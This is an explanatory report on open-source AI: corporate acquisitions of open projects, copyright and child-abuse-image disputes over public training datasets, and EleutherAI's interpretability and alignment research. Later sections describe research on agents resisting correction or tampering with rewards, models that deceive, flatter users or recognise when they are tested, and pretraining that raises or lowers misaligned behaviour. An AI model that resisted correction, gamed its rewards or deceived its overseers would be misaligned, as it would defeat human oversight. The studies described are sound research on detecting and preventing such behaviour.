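Microsoft bought GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in 2018 for $7.5 billion. It promised that GitHub would operate independently and that developers could keep using any programming language or cloud. The European Commission approved the purchase without conditions, partly because making GitHub less open would have reduced its value.

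That prediction has mostly held up. GitHub still hosts the code of Microsoft's competitors, and its users grew from 28 million to more than 150 million. But it has become less independent. When its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced his departure in August 2025, Microsoft decided not to replace him and put GitHub's managers under its AI division.

GitHub users who disliked Microsoft's ownership found it hard to leave. In 2022 the Software Freedom Conservancy urged developers to abandon GitHub, partly because it had trained a paid coding assistant on their public code. Most large projects stayed because their contributors already used it.

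#### Red Hat under IBM

IBM completed its $34 billion purchase of Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, in 2019. IBM promised to preserve Red Hat's independence and its commitment to open source. In 2020 Red Hat announced that it would end CentOS Linux, a free equivalent of its paid system, years earlier than users expected. In 2023 it stopped publishing the complete source code of the paid system, though customers could still get the code, as the software's licences require.

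Red Hat announced these changes itself, and it isn't clear how much influence IBM had. Red Hat made its system harder to copy while staying within the licences. Developers responded by creating AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, two free replacements that remain in use.

#### Slurm under Nvidia

Nvidia already owns another widely used open-source project. In December 2025 it bought SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, which decides when and on which machines each job runs on a supercomputer. NDTV reports that the purchase worried AI specialists who depend on Slurm, and that the Justice Department has examined the deal. Nvidia has promised to keep Slurm open and continue supporting it.

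Slurm's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so Nvidia can't withdraw the existing version. But Nvidia now employs the people who know the software best, and it can decide whether they work first on features for its own chips or for AMD's. A year is too short to tell whether Nvidia will treat both companies' chips equally.

### What a fork can replace

A common reply to worries about new owners is that users can always make a fork, a copy of the code that a separate group develops. Forking works well for software that many companies need. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, adopted a more restrictive licence. Within days, developers forked the last open-source version as Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, took charge of Valkey. Redis added an open-source licence again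 in 2025.

Developers could do the same with Hugging Face's main software libraries, which carry the Apache 2.0 licence. They could also copy most public models, subject to each model's terms. But the software that runs the website is not open source, so they would have to write their own.

They would also have to pay for storage and downloads. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If people download it 100,000 times and the host pays an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, the cost is

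64 × 100,000 × $0.05 = $320,000

Large websites pay less per gigabyte, but Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and pays to host the free ones with fees from about 3% of its users. A new website would need similar income or a generous sponsor.

Copying the models to another site would not bring over their users. Developers upload models to Hugging Face because people look for them there, and those uploads attract the people looking. Private models and user accounts would also stay behind unless their owners moved them. A fork could not use the Hugging Face name, and old software would keep contacting the original website until someone changed its settings.

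Putting a project under a foundation before a dispute arises avoids some of these problems. In 2022 Meta gave PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build models, to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had seats on its first board. No single company can now sell PyTorch or take away its name. The foundation still depends on companies to pay most of the programmers, and companies that employ more of them have more influence.

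A foundation could take over Hugging Face's libraries at little cost and change them to offer several download sites instead of one default. Running the website would cost far more. ModelScope, a similar site that hosts many of the same open models, is a partial alternative, but its owner, Alibaba, publishes competing models.

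## What legal trouble does publishing training data bring?

When a developer publishes its training data, authors can search it for their books, and investigators can check it for illegal images. If the data are private, an author has to guess from the model's answers, or sue and ask the court to order disclosure. Fully open projects therefore take on a legal risk that other developers can partly avoid, even if they all trained on the same text.

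Even if a court rules that copyright law allows a developer to copy text for training, it could still forbid the developer from posting that text online. Training makes copies on the developer's own computers, while posting the text gives a copy to everyone who downloads it.

### The Pile and Books3

EleutherAI released the Pile at the end of 2020 so that anyone could train large language models. The dataset contains 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes) of text from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, computer code, court opinions and Wikipedia (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, *The Pile*, 2021).

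One source, Books3, made up 12% of the training mix. It came from Bibliotik, a members-only site where people shared books without the copyright owners' permission. Books3 held about 197,000 books, estimated by dividing its total size by the average book length. Gao and colleagues included the books because models need long documents to learn to write coherent stories.

The Pile's paper includes a table showing which sources had their authors' consent, and it does not mark Books3 as having it. The Pile's creators argued that American law allowed them to use the books because the use was non-commercial and transformed the books into something with a different purpose. They also published code for rebuilding the Pile without particular sources, but lacked the records to identify individual copyrighted texts.

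Their argument works better for training than for publication. A developer that trains on a novel uses it to calculate weights, but anyone who downloaded Books3 could read the novel. The non-commercial argument also doesn't help companies that used the Pile to build products.

In July 2023, a group of authors that included the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta. They could rely on public information, because Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3 among its training data and EleutherAI's paper described where Books3 came from. The next month The Eye, the website that hosted Books3, removed the dataset after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group. In October another group of authors, including the politician Mike Huckabee, sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI over the same books. The group later dropped its claims against EleutherAI. Authors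 who sued Nvidia in 2024 relied on its public statement that it had trained models on the Pile.

The removals also hurt research. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, and scientists who study these models can no longer get the complete text from its original host.

### What American judges have decided

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on training with copyrighted books in June 2025. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he held that fair use did not cover the library of pirated books Anthropic had kept. Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. The settlement covers books from two other pirate collections, not Books3.

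Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the Silverman case because the authors had offered little evidence that Llama reduced sales of their books. He warned that authors with better evidence could win. He also left open a claim that Meta had passed pirated files to other people while downloading them.

That remaining claim is closer to what a project does when it publishes a dataset. Neither ruling on fair use protects someone who posts whole books online, and rulings by trial judges don't bind other courts. At the price per book that Anthropic paid, settling for every book in Books3 would cost about $590 million, roughly 200 times EleutherAI's annual budget in early 2025. Not every book would qualify for payment, but even a small fraction of that sum would bankrupt a non-profit of EleutherAI's size.

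### LAION-5B and the images behind its links

LAION-5B was a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, the German non-profit that made it, pointed out in LAION (2023) that it distributed links, not images. Anyone training a model had to download the images. Stability AI paid for the dataset's development, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of it.

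In December 2023, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of online services. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed him about his method, which had five steps:

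1. LAION had scored every image for how likely it was to be sexually explicit. Thiel sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches.
3. Thiel searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones and sent those links to PhotoDNA as well. For one part of the dataset, this search started from just 27 matches, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
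4. He ran a detection program from the child-safety group Thorn on images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and sent the likeliest cases to the Canadian centre.
5. He compared exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not look at the images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that they found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. About 30% of the links the researchers checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that the true number of cases was two to five times what he had found.

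LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

#### The cleaned version

A public list is hard to clean because anyone can compare the old and new versions. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, a comparison would have revealed which links led to abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, mostly ones its filters had marked as suspicious (LAION, 2024). The new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with 5.5 billion links. People who still have the old version can use the new one to clean their copies.

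LAION matched its records against 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection groups and found 2,236 suspect links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this an upper bound and says it refutes higher estimates. Many of the links were probably dead by then, so the number that still led to abuse images could be lower. But LAION's claim goes too far, because exact fingerprints find only images that have already been reported and listed, and Thiel noted that they fail if anything in the image has changed.

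Thiel praised the new version but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the old one, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. LAION could not withdraw the models itself because other organisations had trained them.

#### Would anyone have found this in a private dataset?

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. Thiel partly agrees, and told Hendrix that he could do the study only because the data were public. He also said he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and he wanted their owners to open their data to similar checks.

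Companies can audit private data themselves. Fortune (2023) reported that Google examined a LAION dataset it had used to train its image model Imagen, found pornography and racist slurs, and decided in 2022 not to release the model. But outsiders learn of such an audit only if the company discloses it.

Making LAION-5B public did not get it checked quickly for abuse images. The dataset had been public for more than a year and a half before Thiel's report, and 404 Media found that in 2021 LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images in their datasets. Volunteers could not look for the images because searching for them is illegal. Thiel says LAION could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had worked with a child-protection group from the start.

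### German courts and the right to build a dataset

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock-photo website to check that the caption matched. LAION won in court in Hamburg in September 2024. *German Court finds LAION's copying of images non-infringing* (Brüß, 2024) describes this as apparently the first European ruling on the EU's exceptions for text and data mining, which let people copy works to analyse them by computer.

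Hamburg's higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright* (2026), it accepted two separate defences:

- **General data mining.** Anyone may copy a work for analysis unless its owner has objected in a form that machines can read. The photo website had banned automated downloads in ordinary prose. The court held that this wasn't enough, because software has to be able to interpret the objection automatically.
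- **Scientific research.** Non-commercial research organisations may copy works for analysis even if the owner objects. The court found that LAION qualified.

The second defence is more valuable to open projects run by non-profits and universities, because websites can start using machine-readable objections at any time. Both defences concern the copies LAION made for its analysis. LAION then published only links, so its victory would not protect a German project that published the photographs themselves, or the full text of books, as EleutherAI did.

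Kneschke appealed again. The Federal Court of Justice (2026), Germany's highest civil court, described the research exception in its notice of the case and scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026.

A Munich court took a stricter view of training in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. Users could get ChatGPT to reproduce song lyrics with simple requests, and the court concluded that the model contained copies of the lyrics. The data-mining exception covers copying to build a dataset but not copying to train the model, according to a headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's database of court decisions. OpenAI has appealed.

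The Munich ruling could be worse for developers of open-weight models than for OpenAI. If a model's weights contain copies of songs, a developer that publishes the weights distributes those copies with every download. OpenAI keeps its weights private and can filter its chatbot's answers. In the same month, however, England's High Court held that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty Images' photographs and so were not an infringing copy.

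GEMA won without a public dataset because the chatbot's answers were evidence of what the model had memorised. Keeping training data secret therefore does not fully protect a closed developer, though it helps more when a model rarely repeats its training text word for word.

The EU's Court of Justice is considering some of the same questions in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. The Hungarian court asked whether training infringes copyright and whether the data-mining exception applies. The ruling would bind courts throughout the EU, so it could settle the disagreement over training.

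### The Common Pile

EleutherAI responded to these disputes by building a new dataset from text that it could share. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which was made with Hugging Face, Ai2 and several universities. It contains only works in the public domain and works whose licences let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, including commercial ones.

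The hardest part was deciding which licences to trust. People often repost someone else's work under a licence they have no right to give, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". The researchers used only sources where they were confident that the owner had chosen the licence, so they rejected several large collections. For web pages, they first used a program to search for Creative Commons licences. On some of the pages it found, the licence covered only a photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept those where it covered everything. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. They left out text written by AI models because it is unclear whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can be freely licensed.

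These checks can still miss mistakes, and a government report in the public domain may quote a copyrighted book. But the Common Pile should be much easier to defend than Books3.

The Common Pile draws on 30 sources and takes up 7.6 terabytes, most of it computer code. After its makers removed duplicates and low-quality material, 1.8 terabytes remained, or about 460 billion tokens. Ai2's training mix for Olmo 3 was about thirteen times as large.

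#### How the test models did

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. To reach those totals, they repeated much of the text, some of it 16 times in the longer run. They compared the models with others of the same size that were trained on the same number of tokens, and so needed about as much computing. The table gives average scores on all 11 of their tests and on the nine that don't involve programming. It also includes Qwen3 8B, which was trained on far more text.

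| Model | Training tokens | All 11 tests | Without programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

The Comma models beat both Llamas overall but fall slightly behind when the programming tests are excluded. They are good at academic questions but weak on everyday common sense, perhaps because few people publish personal blogs or writing about hobbies and sport under open licences.

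In a smaller but more direct comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from each dataset. The model trained on Comma's data averaged 40.8, ahead of those trained on the Pile (39.6) and every earlier openly licensed dataset, but behind the one trained on FineWeb (43.7), a modern collection of unlicensed web pages.

A developer can avoid unlicensed text with a modest loss in quality, at least for a small model trained only as much as was typical in 2023. The shortage of text matters more for current models. Qwen3 8B trained on about 78 times as many tokens as the cleaned Common Pile contains, and developers can't close that gap by repeating the same documents. But the supply of openly licensed text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

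### Have developers become less willing to publish data?

Some developers have disclosed less since these disputes began. Meta listed the sources of Llama 1's training data in February 2023, but in July it described Llama 2's only as a new mix of publicly available data. It released Llama 2 eleven days after Silverman and the other authors sued, so the suit alone probably doesn't explain the change. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the details from competitors. Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion used safer data but came with less information about their training.

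Kandpal and colleagues say that unlicensed text severely limits what developers can share, and cite the takedowns of the Pile. Nobody can count the datasets that developers decided not to publish, so it is hard to tell how often they feared lawsuits and how often they were keeping ordinary commercial secrets.

Developers that still publish training data have ways to reduce the legal risk, but each has a drawback. LAION shares links and the makers of Apertus share scripts. Both depend on the original websites, so people who rebuild the same dataset a year apart may get different versions. Ai2 has released web text under a licence that covers the collection as a whole, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that such a licence grants no rights to the individual documents, whose authors can still object.

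Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, even if the model is open-source. The official template calls for large developers to name the websites that supplied the most text. An author can learn from the summary that a developer copied a particular website, but not whether it copied a particular book.

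## Why is it hard to do interpretability and alignment research alongside model releases?

EleutherAI built the Pile and its early models so that people outside the large companies could study how language models work. It was interested in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. But EleutherAI spent most of its first two and a half years building models, and by the time it turned to this research, all three of its founders had left.

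Interpretability researchers need a model's weights because the owner of a closed model usually shows them only its text output. A model passes its input through dozens of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. In 2023 Nora Belrose, who later led EleutherAI's interpretability work, and her colleagues published a method called the tuned lens. For each layer, they trained a small translator that converts the layer's numbers into a guess at the next word. Researchers can compare these guesses to see how the model's prediction changes from layer to layer. The method requires the weights, so only the owner can use it on a closed model.

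### The 2021 argument for releasing a model like GPT-3

In EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* (2021), Connor Leahy, one of the founders, argued that some important safety research is possible only with a large trained model. Interpretability requires access to the model itself, and some abilities, such as learning a task well from a few examples in the prompt, appear only in larger models. He thought the first AI able to transform society might be a scaled-up version of the same design. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so he wanted researchers to study models of its size before dangerous ones arrived. But EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do.

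Leahy then argued that withholding the weights would achieve little. By his estimate, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple such a model is to build. Well-funded organisations could copy it, and OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. Leahy also thought that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them.

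Finally, he denied that delay would protect public debate from machine-written propaganda. Troll farms were already cheap, and he thought researchers should study such attacks and develop defences. He compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned to stop faked photographs.

The claim about copying was only partly right. Leahy had reasoned that if "a bunch of random volunteers on the internet" could build a model of GPT-3's size, almost anyone could, but EleutherAI's volunteers never built one more than a ninth as large. BigScience matched GPT-3's size with BLOOM, though only by using a public supercomputer and not until two years after OpenAI's paper.

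Leahy gave no data for either of his 99% figures, and his conclusion depends heavily on who causes the harm. Withholding weights does little if the harm comes mostly from governments and large criminal groups, because they can train their own models. It helps more if thousands of small-time fraudsters cause much of the harm, since a published paper is no use to someone who can't pay for a training run.

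### Models first, research later

EleutherAI released its largest models in 2021 and early 2022. In May 2023, it recalled that alignment at first had a single channel on its Discord server and later grew to many channels and several reading groups. In October 2022, Phang and colleagues listed interpretability among EleutherAI's research areas but noted that this work was still unpublished.

By early 2023, EleutherAI's founders were all working on alignment full-time, Leahy and Sid Black at Conjecture and Leo Gao at OpenAI. Leahy stayed on EleutherAI's board. Other developers were now releasing large models, so the group announced that it was "free to pursue the research we wanted to use these models for".

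The plan still did some of what Leahy promised, since his main aim was to help researchers with few resources. In 2022 a group from MIT and Northeastern University used GPT-J in experiments on changing individual facts stored in a model's weights. Biderman later told the US Senate forum that hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's models. But EleutherAI's own interpretability and alignment research started late, and several of its most committed alignment researchers did their work elsewhere.

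### What got in the way

#### Training took the time and the chips

A training run needs engineers for months before anyone has a model to study. Leahy said in 2022 that dull jobs such as fixing bugs and collecting data often went undone at EleutherAI. He had tried to do his own research there, but it wasn't working, which was one reason he started Conjecture.

Even free computing took up staff time. Biderman told the senators that EleutherAI, LAION and the Canadian institute Mila shared the only major grant for AI research on the US government's largest supercomputer. The laboratory that runs the machine first had to learn how to train language models on it, and EleutherAI's staff had to help.

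#### Alignment researchers found other jobs

The people who cared most about alignment could do more of it as full-time employees elsewhere. Leahy said four of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI went into alignment. This may have been good for alignment research, but EleutherAI had to start again with new people. Some of the work also moved from a public server to private companies.

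Ai2 had the same problem with a different kind of researcher, and lost the core of its Olmo team to Microsoft in 2026. In an account on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked at Ai2, says he thinks he was able to rise quickly because so many senior scientists had gone to closed laboratories. He also says that people who once wanted to be professors now feel pressure to join a company for the money.

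#### Funders chose people and projects

EleutherAI's model releases made some philanthropists who worry about AI risk wary of supporting it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks from AI, turned down an early application from Leahy. A member of the fund later explained that EleutherAI's work had looked mostly like capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful. The fund would have considered paying some of the same people to work on alignment.

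Open Philanthropy later gave EleutherAI $2,642,273 over four years so that Belrose could study interpretability and hire researchers to help her. That is about $660,000 a year, or at least a fifth of EleutherAI's budget in early 2025. It would pay four researchers $150,000 each and leave $60,000 for everything else.

Biderman called the process pleasant and very easy. She and Belrose spent about half an hour explaining their research and another half-hour explaining their plans. Some people at Open Philanthropy were surprised that they shared interests with EleutherAI. The funder was clearly not hostile, but it had apparently thought of EleutherAI as a group that builds models.

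A grant like this keeps the next training run from displacing research, because EleutherAI can't spend the money on a run. But it depends on one person, and it doesn't pay for the shared models and tools that the research uses. Newer funding is also tied to particular questions or studies. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, lists questions for applicants to answer, such as how to find hazardous text in training data without discarding useful science. On Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, researchers have to describe one specific study and request money for it.

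#### Small models may not show the behaviour that matters

EleutherAI could afford only modest models, and some effects appear only in larger ones. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models answer a question more accurately when the people and places in it appear often in the training text. This link emerged about 45% of the way through training in models with 2.8 billion weights or more. It was largely absent in smaller models, so a researcher who studied only those might have concluded that it didn't exist.

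Researchers can now download far larger models, such as Kimi K2, but usually without the training data. Studying advanced behaviour such as long-term planning requires a strong model, and how strong models were trained is usually secret. Researchers who want to find out where a behaviour came from need the training data, so they usually have to use a weaker model.

### How could EleutherAI check that a project is safe?

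In 2023 EleutherAI adopted three conditions for new projects. Volunteers and partners had to be enthusiastic about the project, and it had to be either neglected by others or something EleutherAI could do better than anyone else. It also could not cause a net increase in existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. EleutherAI said it would check this even for projects that seemed likely to help alignment greatly, but did not explain how.

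One practical test is to compare a planned release with the models people can already download. EleutherAI's Pythia models pass easily because the largest has 12 billion parameters, and BLOOM, which is far larger, was already public.

Deciding whether to publish a finding is harder than deciding whether to release a model, because a discovery about how models learn can also show how to train them more cheaply. Leahy has said that EleutherAI made at least two such discoveries before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google researchers published the same idea in January 2022, so EleutherAI's secrecy can't have delayed its spread for long.

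Working in public makes any check difficult, because anyone on EleutherAI's Discord server may have read a project's results before it is ready for review. Phang and colleagues admit that EleutherAI can't examine every discussion as carefully as a major release and relies on its members to share information responsibly. A stricter rule would require a decision before the work begins, ideally by someone with no stake in the project, and private channels for the riskiest topics. This would give up some of the openness that attracts EleutherAI's volunteers.

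### What became of alignment-minetest?

EleutherAI also tried to run an alignment project that had little to do with language models. The team wanted to study corrigibility, the tendency of an AI system to let people correct it or switch it off. According to EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest*, the long-term aim was to demonstrate failures of corrigibility in ordinary AI agents and then find ways to prevent them. The team also wanted to study agents that tamper with their own rewards.

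EleutherAI's researchers chose Minetest, an open-source game engine that resembles Minecraft, because they could inspect and change every part of it. In July 2023 they published Minetester, software for training agents in the game, along with a first agent that had learned to chop wood.

Although the task was simple, agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method flailed about and almost never hit a tree. The agent learned once the team limited it to a few movements, locked its digging action on, and rewarded it for having a tree in view or standing near one.

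The researchers then tried to work out how the agent found trees. When they mirrored a screenshot, its output switched to turning the other way. It still turned towards trees at night, when they look brighter than their surroundings, so it wasn't just steering towards dark areas. In the second of its three layers, they found one artificial neuron that responded fairly consistently to trees, and another in the third. But they could not interpret a large group of features in the second layer, and they never fully understood the agent.

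The team planned to add multiple agents acting at once, recordings of human players and more advanced training methods before studying corrigibility. In 2024 the project's page still described it as in its early stages, and EleutherAI's November 2026 account of its current work does not mention it. The project produced usable software and a partly understood wood-chopping agent, but not the demonstration it was meant to lead to.

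The Minetester team had to build its own tools while companies were making rapid progress with language-model agents, which probably made the project less attractive to volunteers. EleutherAI now studies deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested). Researchers can study all three in language models that other developers have already trained.

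### Pythia, a set of models built for research

EleutherAI had more success when it designed a release around the research. Biderman and colleagues wanted models that differed from each other in as few ways as possible, so that researchers could tell what caused any difference in behaviour. Most developers instead want the best model they can get for their money.

Pythia has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate documents. Each of the 16 models read about 300 billion tokens, and models trained on the same version of the data read it in the same order. The team published 2,464 checkpoints in all, 154 for every model:

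- one from before training
- ten from the first 512 steps, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on
- 143 more, one after every 1,000 steps

The team also published a tool that shows exactly which text a model was trained on at each step. No earlier family of public models offered all of this. BLOOM, for example, had only eight checkpoints for at least one of its sizes.

#### Rerunning the end of training

Biderman and colleagues used these materials to test how the pronouns in training text affect gender bias. They took a checkpoint from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, when 93% of training was complete. They then trained it on the same remaining text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this with models of four sizes. With the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also tried starting 63 billion tokens before the end.

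They then tested how often each model chose the stereotyped pronoun for a person in a given job. Swapping the pronouns reduced this bias at every size. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The experiment works because only the pronouns changed. If the researchers had compared two models trained on different collections of text, thousands of other differences could have explained the result. Researchers need the checkpoint, the data, the order of the data and the training code for this kind of study, not just the final weights.

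#### When do models memorise text?

The fixed order also let Biderman and colleagues test whether models are more likely to memorise text they read late in training. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each passage in its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 32 exactly. If the timing makes no difference, the number of memorised passages in each batch should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for events that happen at random at a steady average rate:

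P(*k*) = λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!

Here *k* is the number of memorised passages in a batch and λ is the average number per batch. The results for the 12-billion-weight model fitted this formula very well. A developer therefore can't keep a model from memorising private text by putting it at the start of training. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting it there, so the developer can discover the problem before paying for the rest of the run.

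#### What Pythia cost, and its limits

The eight Pythia sizes add up to 24.7 billion weights. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training all of them twice took about

6 × (2 × 24.7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 8.9 × 10^22 operations

This is about a twelfth of the computing used in Olmo 3's main run. At the speed and price assumed earlier for Ai2's chips, it would take about 62,000 chip-hours and cost $124,000. The real runs used older chips, which Stability AI provided, so this figure is only a guide to what a similar set of models would cost now. It is less than a fifth of what Belrose's grant pays in a year.

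Each of the original Pythia models came from a single training run, so an odd result might have been an accident of its random starting weights. In 2025 Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained another 45 models, with nine new random starts at each of five small sizes, and released about 7,000 more checkpoints. They found that training mostly followed the same course each time, with a few unusual runs. But their largest model had only 410 million weights, so larger Pythia models could be less consistent.

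### Newer results that relied on open models

Researchers have since used open models to study how training shapes a model's character. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, varying the amount of text about AI behaviour in the training data. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

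Researchers can't run this experiment on a finished model, even with its weights, because the change has to happen during pretraining. They also need pretraining data and code they are free to alter. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues) took a similar approach and published the data, code and weights for SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI helped lead *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a related study on removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data.

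These results may not carry over to the large models that people use. Researchers seeking money for a follow-up point out in Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining* that the benefits depend on when in training the model is given the documents, and can fade with further training. If a company fine-tunes its model far more heavily than Tice and colleagues did, little of the effect might survive.

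Researchers can study other questions with the weights alone. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts inside two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To find sycophancy, for example, they asked a model the same questions with instructions to flatter the user and with instructions not to. They averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, in each case and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, which they called a persona vector, gives the direction in which the activations move when the model becomes more sycophantic.

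They then fine-tuned the models on different datasets and measured how far each dataset moved the model along these directions. The further a model moved along a trait's direction, the more strongly it later displayed that trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). A developer could use this measurement to spot a harmful change before it appears in conversation.

Anthropic could have done such a study privately on its own Claude models. The researchers used open-weight models instead, so anyone can repeat the measurements. This suggests that open models are useful even to researchers who have access to closed ones.

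EleutherAI says it has contributed to more than 200 papers and that its models have been downloaded over 100 million times. Downloads don't measure scientific value, and the papers cover many subjects besides alignment. But Pythia's design has lasted, and Ai2 followed it with Olmicro in 2026. Lambert describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, because a public training recipe lets outsiders answer questions that Ai2 would never have time for. An institute that publishes its training recipes can contribute to alignment research even if its staff spend most of their time training models.

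### Do open releases leave less time for alignment?

The main objection to EleutherAI's plan is that every release also helps people build more powerful AI, and so leaves less time to learn how to control it. A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that AI will become dangerous in *T* years, that a release brings this forward by *s* years, and that it increases the useful alignment research done each year by a fraction *g*. The release leads to more research in total if

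(1 + *g*)(*T* − *s*) > *T*, or *g* > *s* / (*T* − *s*)

A release that brings dangerous AI one month closer has to increase yearly research by 0.8% to make up for the lost time if dangerous AI was ten years away, and by 4.3% if it was two years away. This calculation leaves out misuse and treats all research as equally valuable, but it shows why the same release is harder to justify the sooner someone expects dangerous AI.

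#### Leahy's later position

This may help explain why Leahy became more cautious. Conjecture took seriously the possibility that it had only about five years. From 2022 it kept its research private by default and published models only in exceptional cases. Leahy worried that a simple idea from alignment research might suddenly make models several times more efficient. He said releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake but did not think it was, partly because of the research outsiders had done with it.

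A critique of Conjecture, *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position on releasing LLMs*, accuses its CEO, Leahy, of moving from one extreme to the other with little public explanation and no substantial new evidence. Leahy replied that EleutherAI never had a policy of releasing everything, and the limit in his 2021 argument supports him. But the critics are right that the change was large, since EleutherAI did nearly all of its work in public, whereas Conjecture kept most of its work private.

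Leahy is now the US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for laws against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a personal blog post, *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Buteau reports him as saying in 2026 that Conjecture had ended after turning to products. If that is right, selling products did no more to sustain his alignment research than releasing models had.

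#### Did EleutherAI speed up AI?

EleutherAI's models probably taught the leading companies little, because OpenAI already had a much larger one. But Biderman and colleagues list developers who trained on the Pile, including Microsoft and Nvidia (for a model with 530 billion weights), Meta (for its OPT models), and the makers of China's WuDao. These organisations could have collected their own text, so the Pile may have saved them only weeks or months. Still, it helped people build models larger than GPT-3, which EleutherAI had not planned.

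Biderman's case for public funding also gives the critics some support. She told the senators that open research has always been the main source of innovation in AI, and that key components of every large language model came from researchers who shared their work. If so, open research has also made AI more powerful. Supporters who credit it with that progress have to accept that it shortened the time for alignment, and can argue only that the safety research was worth the lost time.

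#### Who would study closed models?

Biderman's main reply is that if developers stop releasing models, companies will decide who may study AI and which questions they may ask. As an example, she told the senators about Baldur, a model that helps write formal proofs. Google created it with academics but never released it, and the academics lost access when the project ended.

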